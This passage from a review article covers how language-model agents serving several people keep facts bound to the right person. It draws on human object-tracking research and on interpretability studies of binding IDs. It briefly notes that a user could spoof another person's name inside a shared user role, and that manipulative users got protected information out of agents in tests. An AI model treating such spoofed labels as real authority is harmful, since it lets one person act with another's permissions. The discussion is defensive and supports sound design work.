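# Entity and variable binding limits in language model agents that track many parties

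## What it means to keep each fact with the right party

Binding is the link that keeps a fact with the person or thing it belongs to. It matters for agents, which are language models that use tools such as mail, calendars and purchasing systems, because one agent now often works for several people. An agent that stores the right facts under the wrong names can pay the wrong bill or open the wrong file. Psychologists have studied binding in human vision and memory for more than forty years, but research on assistants with several users is very new. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built around one person and came to involve others, and 53 of them date from 2025 or 2026.

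An assistant in a small office might receive messages from four people, each with a request, a permission and a monthly budget.

| Person | Request | Permission | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | book a train to York | read the team calendar | £200 |
| Ben | order two monitors | order equipment | £600 |
| Carla | pay the caterer | open the salary file | £900 |
| Dan | reserve a room for Friday | write to all staff | £350 |

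Each of the four people is an entity, meaning a person, account, object or record that facts belong to. The facts in the other cells are attributes. A binding joins one attribute to its entity, so the table holds twelve bindings. If finance raises Dan's budget on Wednesday, the assistant also has to keep the bindings correct as the facts change. Researchers call this entity tracking.

An assistant that remembers the twelve attributes but not their bindings has no way to tell which attribute belongs to which person. Four budgets can go to four people in 24 ways, and so can four requests and four permissions. The same attributes can therefore form 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 different tables, only one of which is correct.

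Psychologists and neural-network researchers met this problem long before it appeared in language models. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people register colours and shapes separately and that focused attention is the "glue" that joins them. Without it, features can recombine into "illusory conjunctions", such as a shape in its neighbour's colour. Connectionists, who model thought with networks of simple units, had a similar problem in building their networks. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has some units for colour and others for shape: a red apple beside a green pear activates the same units as a green apple beside a red pear. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*,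 proposed a solution called variable binding. It multiplies every number in the pattern for a role by every number in the pattern for its value, then adds up the results for all the pairs (Ben ⊗ £600 + Carla ⊗ £900, and so on). Each value can be recovered exactly if no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the other roles' patterns. As more roles are filled, the patterns become less distinct and the memory gets gradually worse, with no fixed number at which it is full.

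Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue in *Beyond binding* that, for vision, the puzzle may be an artifact of assuming that the brain handles colour, shape and motion in separate modules, when the visual cortex responds to features that naturally occur together. That argument barely applies to the office example, because Ben and £600 don't naturally occur together and finance can change the figure tomorrow.

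### One wrong order, five causes

Suppose the assistant orders Ben's monitors for £850, although his budget is £600. The purchase record shows only that the order should not have gone through. At least five different failures could have caused the mistake.

The assistant may fail to retrieve Ben's limit from earlier in a long conversation and give a plausible figure, such as £1,000, instead. In a swap error, the model has retained every figure but assigns one to the wrong entity, here giving Carla's £900 as Ben's limit. Chen and colleagues found reports of the same confusion in homes, care settings and shared cars, where assistants attached one person's conversation history to another person and used it to personalise answers. An outdated value belongs to the right person but is no longer current. Ben's limit was £900 until Monday, when finance cut it to £600.

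The order can also go wrong when the assistant has matched every fact to the right person. Suppose Carla, who heads the office, has written that nobody may exceed a budget this month, and Ben has written that the monitors are urgent and the order should go ahead regardless. The assistant attributes both messages correctly but follows Ben, which is a wrong choice between conflicting authorities. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures to carry out the senior person's instruction as "authority/constraint binding", but a model can make these errors even when it has every name and rank right.

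The fault can also lie in the harness, the ordinary software around a model that labels messages, stores state and runs tools. Suppose the model requests the budget of whoever is writing. If the harness lacks an access check, it can return Carla's record when someone else is writing, and the model then reasons correctly from the wrong record. In one such case in the review by Chen and colleagues, two people ran the same application in separate sessions on a shared server, with a common cache that did not distinguish between them.

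A missing check is often only one cause of an error. A purchasing tool that compared every order with the buyer's own budget would have refused the £850 order whatever had gone wrong in the model. Yang and colleagues recommend authorization checks outside the model because manipulative users in their tests got protected information out of it. But the budget check works only if the harness supplies the buyer's name, because if the model fills in that field and writes "Carla", the order passes.

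### Telling the causes apart

The order alone doesn't show which failure occurred. An easy next step is to ask about every cell of the table many times and see how the wrong answers are distributed. Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026), in *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, did this with people. They showed three coloured dots, waited four seconds and had each person reproduce the colour and place of all three. Their statistical model treats answers near the true value as correct, answers near another dot's value as misattributions, and answers spread evenly over the whole range as guesses about something forgotten. In the office example, an answer of "£1,000", which is nobody's figure, suggests a lost fact, while "£900" suggests that Carla's figure was attached to the wrong person.

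Asking about Carla's budget as well shows whether the agent has swapped it with Ben's, which a question about Ben alone can't reveal. If the agent answers £600, it has exchanged the two figures, which Tabi and colleagues call a symmetric swap. If it gives any other answer, the error went only one way.

Even a clear answer of "£900" can have several explanations. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022) describe three for human memory in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*. A person may have lost the binding, may have no memory of the item and offer another remembered value as a sensible guess, or may have every binding intact but remember the cue imprecisely and so retrieve the wrong item. In their first experiment, ten people saw six ellipses and then had to give the location of the one with a certain orientation. People made more swaps with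 rounder ellipses, whose orientation is harder to remember, and the size of their errors about orientation alone predicted how many. They conclude that imprecise memory of cues could account for all the swaps in these tasks. The equivalent in an office would be a model that has the right budgets for Ben and Bea but looks up the wrong colleague because their names are similar.

It therefore matters whose value the model gives instead of Ben's. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, found that when the cue was a location, people most often reported the item nearest to it. Blind guesses among the remembered values would instead pick Ana's, Carla's and Dan's about equally often. This kind of evidence is weaker for a language model than for a person using a colour wheel, because a model that has lost Ben's figure may well produce another one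 from the conversation, which looks just like a swap.

To catch an outdated value, the tester needs the history of each fact. In the story above, £900 is both Carla's present budget and Ben's old one, so if the assistant gives £900 for Ben, the tester can't tell whether it swapped the two people or failed to update. A careful test uses a different figure for each past and present value. If the assistant has chosen wrongly between authorities, it answers all twelve questions correctly but the order still goes out, and the order stops going out once the tester removes Ben's message about urgency. Muses-Bench, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, includes a comparison between requests that agree and requests that conflict. A fault in the harness is the hardest to find by questioning, because a model that received Carla's record under Ben's name will give £900 for Ben every time. The tester can find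 the cause only in the log of what the tool returned.

### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. The context window is the limited stretch of tokens it can process at once. Ben's budget can affect the order only if it is in that window, either because someone wrote it there or because the harness fetched it from storage.

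*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses an example with two people: Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city Bob lives in. The model could have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can only learn where this Bob lives from the text. So the binding between Bob and Thailand has to exist in the activations, the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes the text, and not in the weights, the lasting numbers set by training.

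Those activations build up in layers. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that each layer adds to, and this running total is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens. In each layer, the model scores the earlier tokens by how well they match the current one, then adds a mix of their contents, weighted by those scores, to the current token's stream. When a question about Ben's budget arrives, attention carries the "600" to the position where the answer forms. Attention lets the route depend on the text, whereas in ordinary networks, as Greff and colleagues observe, training largely fixes the routes along which information travels.

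The stream can run out of room. According to *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how the layers of language models pass information to one another, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, tracks the positions of items in a list within a space of only three dimensions. When many items crowd that space, the model has trouble copying the right one. This is interference, a loss of accuracy caused by other items in memory or context rather than by the passage of time.

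To find out which activations matter, researchers use activation patching: they copy internal activity from one run of a model into another and see what changes. Feng and Steinhardt, who call the method causal mediation analysis, describe four steps, which in the office would go like this:

1. Run the model on a text that gives Ben £600, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second text that gives Ben £450.
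3. Take the activations at Ben's budget from the second run and put them in the same place in the first, leaving everything else as it was.
4. Ask the model for Ben's budget.

If the answer changes to £450, the activity at that spot carried the amount; if it stays at £600, that activity played no part in the answer. A change at one token would normally spread to the tokens after it, so in step 3 Feng and Steinhardt freeze the later activations at their old values, which confines the test to what that one spot stores. Patching can show what causes an answer, while asking the model questions shows only a pattern of answers. But patching requires access to the model's internals, and someone investigating a failure in a commercial agent usually has only its messages and logs.

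### Several people in one user role

Before text reaches the model, the harness formats it with a chat template, which labels each part as system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user (what the person wrote) or assistant (what the model wrote). Some templates add a developer role. The usual labels don't identify which user is writing.

Developers work around this by putting everyone's messages into the single user role, each labelled with the sender's name. The office assistant would receive one block of user text, such as "Ana: book a train to York; Ben: order two monitors; Carla: pay the caterer". Yang and colleagues contrast this with a template that has a separate role for each person, but none of the interfaces they tested offered one.

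The harness writes the label "user", but a name inside the block is ordinary text. Unless the harness guards against it, Dan can type "Carla: approved" just as Carla can.

Yang and colleagues also argue that training leaves a model with no explicit representation of user identity, because models learn from conversations with one user and from human preferences reduced to one score. They infer this from the format of the data, and the point is easy to overstate. The names are in the text, and a model that can keep Alice in Paris and Bob in Bangkok has at least some of what it needs to keep Ben's budget separate from Carla's. The style of labelling also seems to matter little, since the models' performance at controlling access stayed stable whether Yang and colleagues marked names with "says", a colon or XML tags. Their tests don't show whether giving each person a separate role would work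 better.

The flat layout also makes it harder to tell whose instructions count. A principal is a person the agent acts for and whose instructions have authority. Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan are principals, but the caterer is not, even though the caterer's invoice is in the same context window and may well contain the words "pay immediately". The assistant has to bind the amount on the invoice to the caterer without treating the caterer's words as instructions to follow.

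Authority can also differ by subject. Carla decides about budgets, while Ben can cancel his own request for monitors without asking her. Authority is therefore another attribute that an assistant can lose, assign to the wrong person or leave out of date, just as it can with a budget. If the assistant obeyed the wrong person, an investigator has to check whom it had recorded as being in charge before blaming its judgement.

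## People tracking moving objects and their identities

In the office example, the facts change but the names don't, so a question about Ben always includes a name to look up. For almost forty years, psychologists have tested people on a harder version of the problem, in which the entities look identical and only their past movements distinguish them. In multiple object tracking, a person follows several marked objects among identical moving ones. In multiple identity tracking, the person must also know which object is which. People are much better at the first task, so someone can follow the right objects and still mix up their names.

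### Following identical crosses

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, introduced the first task with seven students and ten white crosses on a black screen. A trial went like this:

1. The crosses stood still while between one and five of them flashed for ten seconds. The flashing crosses were the targets and the others were distractors.
2. The flashing stopped, so that all ten looked the same, and they began to move. Each changed speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds.
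3. The student stared at a square in the middle of the screen. If the student's eyes moved more than two degrees away from it, the computer ended the trial. (A degree of visual angle is about a centimetre seen from 60 centimetres away.)
4. After at least three seconds, a solid square replaced one of the crosses for about a twelfth of a second. The student had to press a key if that cross was a target and do nothing if it was a distractor.

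Up to three distractors could flash before the target did, so pressing at every flash didn't work. The students had to follow each target from the start, because nothing on the screen at any one moment distinguished targets from distractors. They missed 9.3% of the target flashes, and with five targets they still caught 85.6%, although some students did far better than others. According to *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* (Hudson, Howe and Little, 2012), later studies have mostly found a limit of three to five objects, with higher scores among people such as radar operators.

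Pylyshyn and Storm explained the result with a theory of visual indexes, called FINSTs, for "fingers of instantiation". Like a finger resting on an object, an index stays on the object as it moves, without needing a description of its colour or shape. The visual system has only a few indexes and assigns them early, before the person attends to anything in particular. Once all the indexes are in use, the person can't follow another object.

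The obvious alternative was that people move a single focus of attention quickly from target to target. In Pylyshyn and Storm's description of this procedure, the viewer stores the location of every target, returns attention to the first stored location, takes the nearest object to be the target, stores its new location and goes on to the next. The procedure picks the wrong object whenever a distractor is closer to the stored location than the target is when attention returns.

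Pylyshyn and Storm's second experiment tested whether people could track several objects by moving a single focus of attention from one to the next. Four targets and four distractors moved at about eight degrees per second, and every target always had another object within 1.5 degrees, so a procedure that worked this way would very likely confuse the two. Pylyshyn and Storm simulated the procedure on the same animations that people would see. Even with attention moving at the fastest speed in the literature, it scored below 8%, or below 20% if it also predicted where each target was heading. The most generous version, which guessed when it had lost a target, stayed below about 40%. Eleven graduate students recognised 87% of the target flashes.

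### Fixed pointers or a shared resource

The number of objects people can follow depends on how fast the objects move, which it shouldn't if people have a fixed number of pointers. In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) showed people sixteen green circles, marked between one and eight as targets, and let each person raise the speed until they could only just follow all the targets for about five seconds. The top speed fell with every target added, and it fell by 30% from one target to two. People could follow eight slow objects but only one very fast one. With four independent pointers, the top speed should have stayed the same for one to four targets and then dropped. When people later did the task at the speeds they had chosen, they were right about 94% of the time, however many targets they had.

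Alvarez and Franconeri concluded that tracking draws on a resource that people divide among the targets. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that fast objects are too blurred to see, because people can follow one object at speeds at which they cannot follow two.

In a second experiment they varied how close the objects could come to one another. People followed four of eight discs for twelve seconds and then clicked on the four they believed were targets. Some of those clicks are lucky guesses, so the researchers worked out the number of objects a person had really tracked, C, from the proportion of correct clicks, P:

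P = [C + (n − C) × (n − C)/(m − C)] / n

Someone who has tracked three of four targets among eight objects clicks on those three and guesses the fourth from the remaining five, averaging 3.2 correct clicks, or 80%. By a measure that corrects for this guessing, people tracked 3.5 fast discs when the discs stayed well apart but only 2.4 when they could come within 0.67 degrees of each other. With slow discs, crowding reduced the number only from 3.6 to 3.3. Alvarez and Franconeri propose that a target with less attention on it has a blurrier region around it, which a distractor can enter.

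Alvarez and Franconeri's curve falls smoothly past four targets. This counts against a reply open to defenders of pointers, that a fixed number of pointers share a common supply of attention, because performance should then drop sharply once the pointers run out. Pylyshyn and Storm's data had already suggested that targets share attention. Their students made more errors and responded more slowly with each increase in the number of targets, and Pylyshyn and Storm accepted that a purely parallel process would produce this only if its resources were limited.

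A stronger reply is that speed may impair tracking through near-collisions, since fast objects pass close to one another more often, and not by using up attention. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, tested whether faster targets get less attention. They made targets and distractors flicker at different rates, 10 and 12 times a second, to separate the brain's electrical responses to the two groups. In the experiment on speed, 17 people followed four of eight discs. As the discs sped up, the share of trials with all four targets right fell from 97% to 82%, but the brain's extra response to targets, compared with distractors, did not shrink. It also did not shrink in a second experiment that added distractors. The same laboratory had earlier found that it does shrink when people have more targets to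 follow.

So each target gets less attention when there are more of them, while faster or more crowded targets need more attention. This fits a shared resource, but not one that people divide according to how hard each object is to follow. The recordings come only from trials in which people got every target right, so they can't show whether attention had slipped on trials with errors.

It is still unclear whether people track targets simultaneously or in quick succession. The 1988 simulation assumed that attention sweeps across the space between two objects. In *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, Ayare and Srivastava (2024) cite later evidence that it jumps from one to the other. They also cite Holcombe and Chen's finding that the tracking limit for two targets is nearly half the limit for one, and the limit for three is nearly a third. A single tracker switching between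 targets would produce roughly this result, but so would several trackers sharing a limited resource. Alvarez and Franconeri declined to choose between these explanations.

People seem to have separate capacities for tracking objects on the left and right sides of the visual field. Hudson and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Alvarez and Cavanagh placed targets on one or both sides of the point where people were looking. People did as well with two targets on each side as with two targets in all, but much worse with four on the same side. Each half of the visual field goes first to the opposite half of the brain, so Alvarez and Cavanagh proposed two trackers, each able to handle two targets but not four. This result is compatible with either two slots per side or a separate supply of some resource for each side. The two trackers may work differently, since *Location- and Object-Based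 Representational Mechanisms Account for Bilateral Field Advantage* (2024) reports different patterns of brain activity for the left and right sides, though people performed equally well on both. Hudson and colleagues found in their own experiments that the two sides were not completely independent.

### Knowing which one is which

Scores in multiple object tracking don't show when a person confuses one target with another, because both are still targets. In 2004 Pylyshyn exposed such errors by giving each target a label at the start of the trial and asking for the labels at the end. According to the abstract of *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, people were poor at recalling the identities of objects they had tracked successfully. Ayare and Srivastava report that when the objects moved for ten seconds, people found 70% of the targets but got only 30% of the labels right.

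This is hard to reconcile with the theory of indexes. If an index has stayed on the same object throughout, a person who knew the object's label at the start should know it at the end. One explanation is that tracking uses internal names that the rest of the mind can't access. The review *Multiple-target tracking in human and machine vision* compares them to a local variable in a subroutine, which the program that calls the subroutine can't use. Another explanation is that indexes sometimes switch to the wrong object when two objects pass close together, as objects often did in Pylyshyn's displays.

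Ayare and Srivastava ran two experiments on the gap between tracking objects and remembering their identities. In the first, 13 people watched 14 identical circles move for five seconds. Between one and eight of the circles were numbered targets, and participants then had to pick out the targets and give each its number. Identity accuracy stayed close to tracking accuracy with one or two targets. There was some sign of a gap with three, and from four upwards the gap was clear and the evidence for it became very strong.

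Some of that widening would happen even if people guessed every identity, because guesses are right less often when there are more targets. A person who tracks every target but assigns the numbers at random gets one right on average, which is 50% with two targets and 12.5% with eight. But random numbering would also leave a large gap at two and three targets, so people must have known most of the identities there.

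The second experiment, modelled on the shell game, tested whether close encounters between targets caused the identity errors. Twelve people first found the fastest speed at which they could follow two, three or four targets without error. They then watched numbered targets that circled and rapidly changed order but never came within four degrees of each other. Ayare and Srivastava removed the trials in which anyone lost a target. In the remaining main trials, people misnumbered 15.4% of the targets when there were three and 20% when there were four. With two targets the rate was 5.8%, too low to determine whether people were making real identity errors.

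Ayare and Srivastava take this as support for tracking without indexes but say it isn't definitive. Four degrees may not be enough to keep an index in place, and an index could still be used for tracking even if it is useless for recall. Another weakness of the design is that each display had only one distractor, so a person could have followed just the distractor and known that every other object was a target. Pylyshyn and Storm had always shown at least as many distractors as targets to prevent this.

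In Ayare and Srivastava's own model, a person keeps a list of labels in mind, perhaps by reciting it, and matches it to the positions of the targets in some spatial order. When the order changes faster than the person can update the list, they assign labels to the wrong objects. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Spatial Configuration in Multiple Identity Tracking*, also found that keeping track of identities depends on layout. Their participants followed four targets, each with its own colour or shape at the start, and picked out about 98% of them. The researchers then showed one target with an identity and asked whether the two matched. When the identities were colours, people answered correctly 89.5% of the time if the targets kept their outline as a four-sided figure, but 80.7% if one target crossed the line between two others, although they tracked the targets just as well.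 They were especially likely to confuse the target that crossed with those two.

People can track three or four moving objects if they only need to follow them as a set, but only one or two if they must tell them apart, according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews the research for designers of moving charts, whose viewers may have to remember which dot is which country. The lower limit also applies when people have to remember an object's history, which Saiki studied by asking people whether tracked objects had changed colour, size or path.

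Zhao and colleagues appear to have found better performance than that. Their question had two possible answers, so a person who guessed would be right half the time. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, scores between 81% and 90% mean that they knew the identities of roughly two and a half to three of the four targets. The limit of one or two identities is probably not constant, and neither is the limit of four targets.

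#### The competition between "what" and "where"

Tracking objects' positions competes with remembering their identities. Jiang and colleagues review work by Cohen and colleagues in which people told to concentrate on locations got better at tracking locations and worse at tracking identities, even when the identities stayed visible until the test. The simplest explanation is that both tasks use the same attention. The main alternative is that the brain has separate systems for positions and identities, each with its own limit, though these systems could still compete for attention. In *Tracking Moving Identities*, Pinto, Scholte and Lamme (2012) compared brain activity as people tracked familiar and unfamiliar objects, and concluded that recognising an object takes further effort after attention has reached its location.

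Oksama and Hyönä proposed a step-by-step model of how people track moving objects and their identities. In their model, people hold each link between an identity and a location in a temporary store, and the link decays as the object moves away from its last known location. People refresh the links by attending to the targets one at a time. If there are too many targets, or they move too fast, links are lost before people can refresh them.

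Eye movements support the model. In *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking*, Hyönä, Li and Oksama (2019) reviewed the published recordings and found that people tracking identical objects often look at the empty space between them, whereas people who need the identities look from one target to the next. Jiang and colleagues add that these shifts become more frequent when the objects move faster, which is consistent with each link going out of date sooner. The measured amount of looking at empty space depends partly on how researchers score it. One study found that people's gaze was nearest to the centre of three targets 66% of the time, but studies that counted only looks close to that centre found between about 4% and 30%.

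Hudson and colleagues found that people did better when targets were spread over both sides of the screen than when they were all on one side, contrary to the model's prediction. If a single focus of attention visits every target in turn, spreading them out should bring no benefit. After each trial of following coloured discs, people answered two yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get both right 25% of the time. They got both right on 77% of trials when they had one group of discs to follow. With two groups, they got both right on 61% of trials when the groups were on opposite sides and 54% when they were on the same side. A repeat with an eye tracker, to make sure that people kept looking at the centre, gave 57% and 51%. The benefit was smaller than in ordinary tracking, but it still means that refreshing can't be entirely serial, or can't depend on one resource for the whole visual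 field.

People are also poor at noticing when an attribute passes from one object to another. In *Multiple event monitoring*, Wu and Wolfe (2016) asked participants to watch moving items for a change in one of them or an exchange between two, much as a guard might watch a crowd for someone who abandons a bag or trades bags with someone else. Participants could monitor only two or three items for such events, though they could track the positions of about six of them. Making each item a different cartoon animal made no difference.

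### Telling a swap from a dropped target

A click on a distractor at the end of a trial has two likely explanations. The person may have dropped the target, meaning they stopped following it and later guessed. Or they may have mistaken a distractor for the target as the two passed, and confidently followed the distractor from then on. The literature also calls this second event a swap, but it differs from a swap error between two people's budgets because one of the two objects was never a target.

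In *Swapping or Dropping?*, Drew and colleagues used brain recordings to distinguish dropping a target from swapping it for a distractor. They measured the contralateral delay activity, an electrical signal that grows with the number of objects a person is holding in mind. The signal should weaken when someone drops one of three targets, but not when they swap it for a distractor, because they are still holding three objects. Labels on the targets add information the signal lacks, since they show when someone has mixed up two targets with each other.

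| Event | Objects chosen at the end | Labels | Objects still followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets change places | all correct | two wrong | same number |
| A distractor takes a target's place | one wrong | one wrong | same number |
| The person drops a target | one wrong, unless a guess is lucky | one wrong, unless a guess is lucky | one fewer |

Only the first row is a swap error in the sense of the office table.

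Swaps also happen when nothing moves, as in the memory tests with dots and ellipses. Bays estimated that with eight items to remember, more than a third of answers were swaps. Earlier methods, which relied on assumptions about how ordinary imprecision spreads the answers, had suggested considerably fewer. Williams, Robinson and Brady (2022), in *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of “Swaps” in Visual Working Memory Experiments*, warn that such estimates always depend on a model of memory. Very imprecise recall of the right item can land near another item's value by accident, so researchers have to decide how much imprecision to expect before estimating how many answers were swaps.

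Still, forgetting doesn't explain all the errors. *Forgetting What Was Where* (2012) found that people's wrong answers about where an object had been clustered around the places where other objects had been. If people lost whole objects at a time, those answers would scatter over the screen. Sensible guessing among remembered places could also produce such clusters, but McMaster and colleagues found evidence against that explanation in their experiment with ellipses, and again in a second experiment with directions of motion.

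Recordings of brain activity support the same conclusion, though they don't agree on every detail. *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* (Alleman, Panichello and colleagues, 2024) found that monkeys made swaps when selecting an item, after remembering the items correctly. In *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* (2026), researchers could use people's brain activity to reconstruct the location they wrongly reported, but not the correct one. This is evidence against guessing, because the wrong item was actively in memory, but it also makes an intact memory of the correct item less likely. Both findings could hold if the correct item fades once the wrong one has been selected.

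### What has no counterpart in text

A person tracking a moving object has to keep updating the link between its identity and its location, because the location changes even when nothing else about the object does. In text, a binding changes only when someone writes something new. Ben's limit remains £600 through any number of messages about trains and caterers, until finance changes it. Text also has no exact equivalent of two discs drifting past each other. The closest is a pair of similar names, but their similarity stays constant.

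Tracking displays also use identical objects, so people must rely on the objects' history to tell them apart. Facts about Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan normally appear beside their names. A log that labeled every message only as "user" would be closer to the laboratory task, although each message would still have a fixed position in the text.

The lack of a written record probably matters most. Hudson and colleagues adjusted the speed of their discs for each person until that person scored about 75% in the easiest condition. The average speed was 12.1 degrees per second when the colours stayed visible during the movement, and 4.7 when the discs turned black after three seconds. Different people were tested in each case, but the gap is large. Lyu, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Brain Activation of Identity Switching in Multiple Identity Tracking Task*, had four targets exchange their letters mid-trial.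 The letters stayed visible until the movement ended, and people then identified a target correctly 82% of the time, against 84% when no letters were exchanged, a difference well within chance.

Jiang and colleagues note that a viewer can inspect a still chart repeatedly, while an animated one keeps changing. A language model can likewise return to text for as long as it remains in the context window. It can still retrieve the wrong line, as people do in memory tests without any motion. But the human limit of four objects, or of one or two identities, can't be used to estimate how many pairings a model can recall, so researchers have had to measure that on models themselves.

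## How a language model looks up which attribute belongs to whom

When someone asks the office assistant for Ben's budget, the context window contains the budgets of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan. The model has to pick Ben's £600 out of four similar figures. Since 2023, researchers have used activation patching to study how models do this. They have found several mechanisms, and the best known relies almost entirely on the order in which things appear in the text.

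### Labels shared by a name and its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID. In their example text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model would add one label to its activations at "Alice" and "France" and another at "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it would look for the country with Bob's label. The label contains no information about Bob or Thailand, so the model could use it for the second pair in any other text.

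The researchers tested this on LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta. If the activations at "France" hold only the country and its label, then replacing them with activations from a text whose first country is Italy should make the model answer Rome for Alice and still answer Bangkok for Bob. The model's answers changed in this way. When they also replaced Alice's activations with another person's, the model gave the new country's capital for the new person and rated all the candidate answers for Alice about equally likely.

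They also tested whether the link depended only on the words' positions. These models process a word's position separately from its content, so the researchers could make a word appear to be elsewhere in the text. Swapping the two names' positions in this way hardly changed the answers. Swapping the countries' positions had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about.

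The labels turned out to have a simple form. At each country, the activity that matters is roughly a sum:

activity at the country = pattern for the country + pattern for the label

The same holds for names. Researchers can't observe a label's pattern alone, but they can isolate the difference between two labels by averaging:

1. Average the activations at the second country over several hundred texts, and do the same for the first country.
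2. Subtract one average from the other. The individual countries largely cancel out, which leaves the difference between the labels.
3. In a new text, add this difference at the first country and subtract it at the second. The labels change places but the countries stay where they are.

Feng and Steinhardt did this for the countries, the names, and both at once, then measured how often the model still gave the answers the text supports.

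| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| countries only | 0% | 3% |
| names only | 0% | 1% |
| countries and names | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging the labels on one side only makes the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The model makes this symmetric swap, which psychologists also look for in people, with every name and country still in memory. Exchanging the labels on both sides makes them match again and restores the right answers. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The experiment shows that mismatched labels are enough to cause a swap error, but it doesn't measure how often mismatches arise without intervention.

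One possible cause of binding errors is labels that are too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two entity-attribute pairs similar labels, the model's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance with two candidates. Labels that were far enough apart worked well, even when the researchers had made them by mixing other labels.

The labels also carry over between subjects. With three pairs in the text, the researchers replaced the labels in a task about capitals with labels measured in a task about favourite foods. The model answered 80% of questions correctly, compared with 88% using labels from the capitals task itself and 33% by chance. In multiple-choice questions, however, the model they tested stored each option together with its letter, without a label to link them.

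Models seem to learn labels when shortcuts won't work. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". They then swapped the labels and counted how often the network gave the other attribute. It did so 23% of the time after training with a vocabulary of five words, and nearly always with larger vocabularies. The rate fell to 44% if each word had served only as a name or only as an attribute during training. A network without attention learned the labels as well as a standard one. Commercial models learn from far more varied text, so they probably have something similar. But the binding task had only two pairs, and Li and Webb say it is unclear how such learning happens in large models.

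### What the label records

The labels seem to differ mostly by order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used texts that list what is in each of seven boxes. One text begins with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected Llama2-7B's activations at the box's letter in the question and searched for the directions along which these activations varied most. In the middle layers, one direction arranged the boxes from first to last. They call the low-dimensional space containing this direction the ordering subspace.

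Moving the activations for Box Z one step along that direction changed the model's answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. Three steps also gave map, while four skipped the coat in Box L and gave the string in Box T. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed length can stay within one range or skip the next.

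The direction records order, not just how far into the text a word is. Filler words at the start push every later word along without changing the order, and the length of the filler had almost no correlation with a box's place on the direction. The order was still there when the researchers rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were merely "scattered around", with no object in any box, so the direction doesn't record ownership either.

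That last result suggests how the assistant could go wrong. Suppose a message lists four names but only three budgets, because Ana's is still undecided. A model that matched the lists purely by order would give Ben's budget to Ana, Carla's to Ben and Dan's to Carla. None of these studies tested such a list, and a capable model may well handle it. But *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order, whatever the items are, as a common finding.

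Order alone would not identify an entry in the office table, because Ben has a request and a permission as well as a budget. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts in which each person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found a grid much like the table in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models. One direction in the activations records whose attribute it is, by order of introduction, and another records which kind of attribute it is. When the researchers shifted the activations for a question about where one person lives by one place along the second direction, the model became more likely to answer with the next kind of attribute for the same person. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions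 had little or no effect.

Attributes with related meanings are closer together on the grid. For example, a person's current job and side job are closer to each other than either is to a job they hate. If closeness on the grid causes confusion, as closeness of labels did in Feng and Steinhardt's test, an assistant would confuse Ben's monthly budget with his limit per order more readily than with his permission. A test that only compares people would miss this binding error because both attributes are in Ben's row.

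### Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim

Feng and Steinhardt worked mostly with two or three pairs, and Dai and colleagues with seven. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to twenty groups and found that looking up an attribute by its order becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. Models compensate by using two other ways of looking it up.

Their example is a text that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The model could find the answer in three ways:

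- In positional retrieval, it works out that Tim is in the fourth group and takes the food or drink from that group.
- In lexical retrieval, it keeps the name "Tim" and takes whatever is in the group with that name.
- In reflexive retrieval, it has already picked up a pointer to the word "tea" and follows the pointer back to that word.

All three mechanisms give "tea", so the answer to an ordinary question doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote another text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked the model what Ann loves. The model collects what it needs for the answer at the last token of the question. They saved the activity at that token, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer itself, and copied it into the run about Tim. After this change, the three mechanisms lead to different places in the original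 text.

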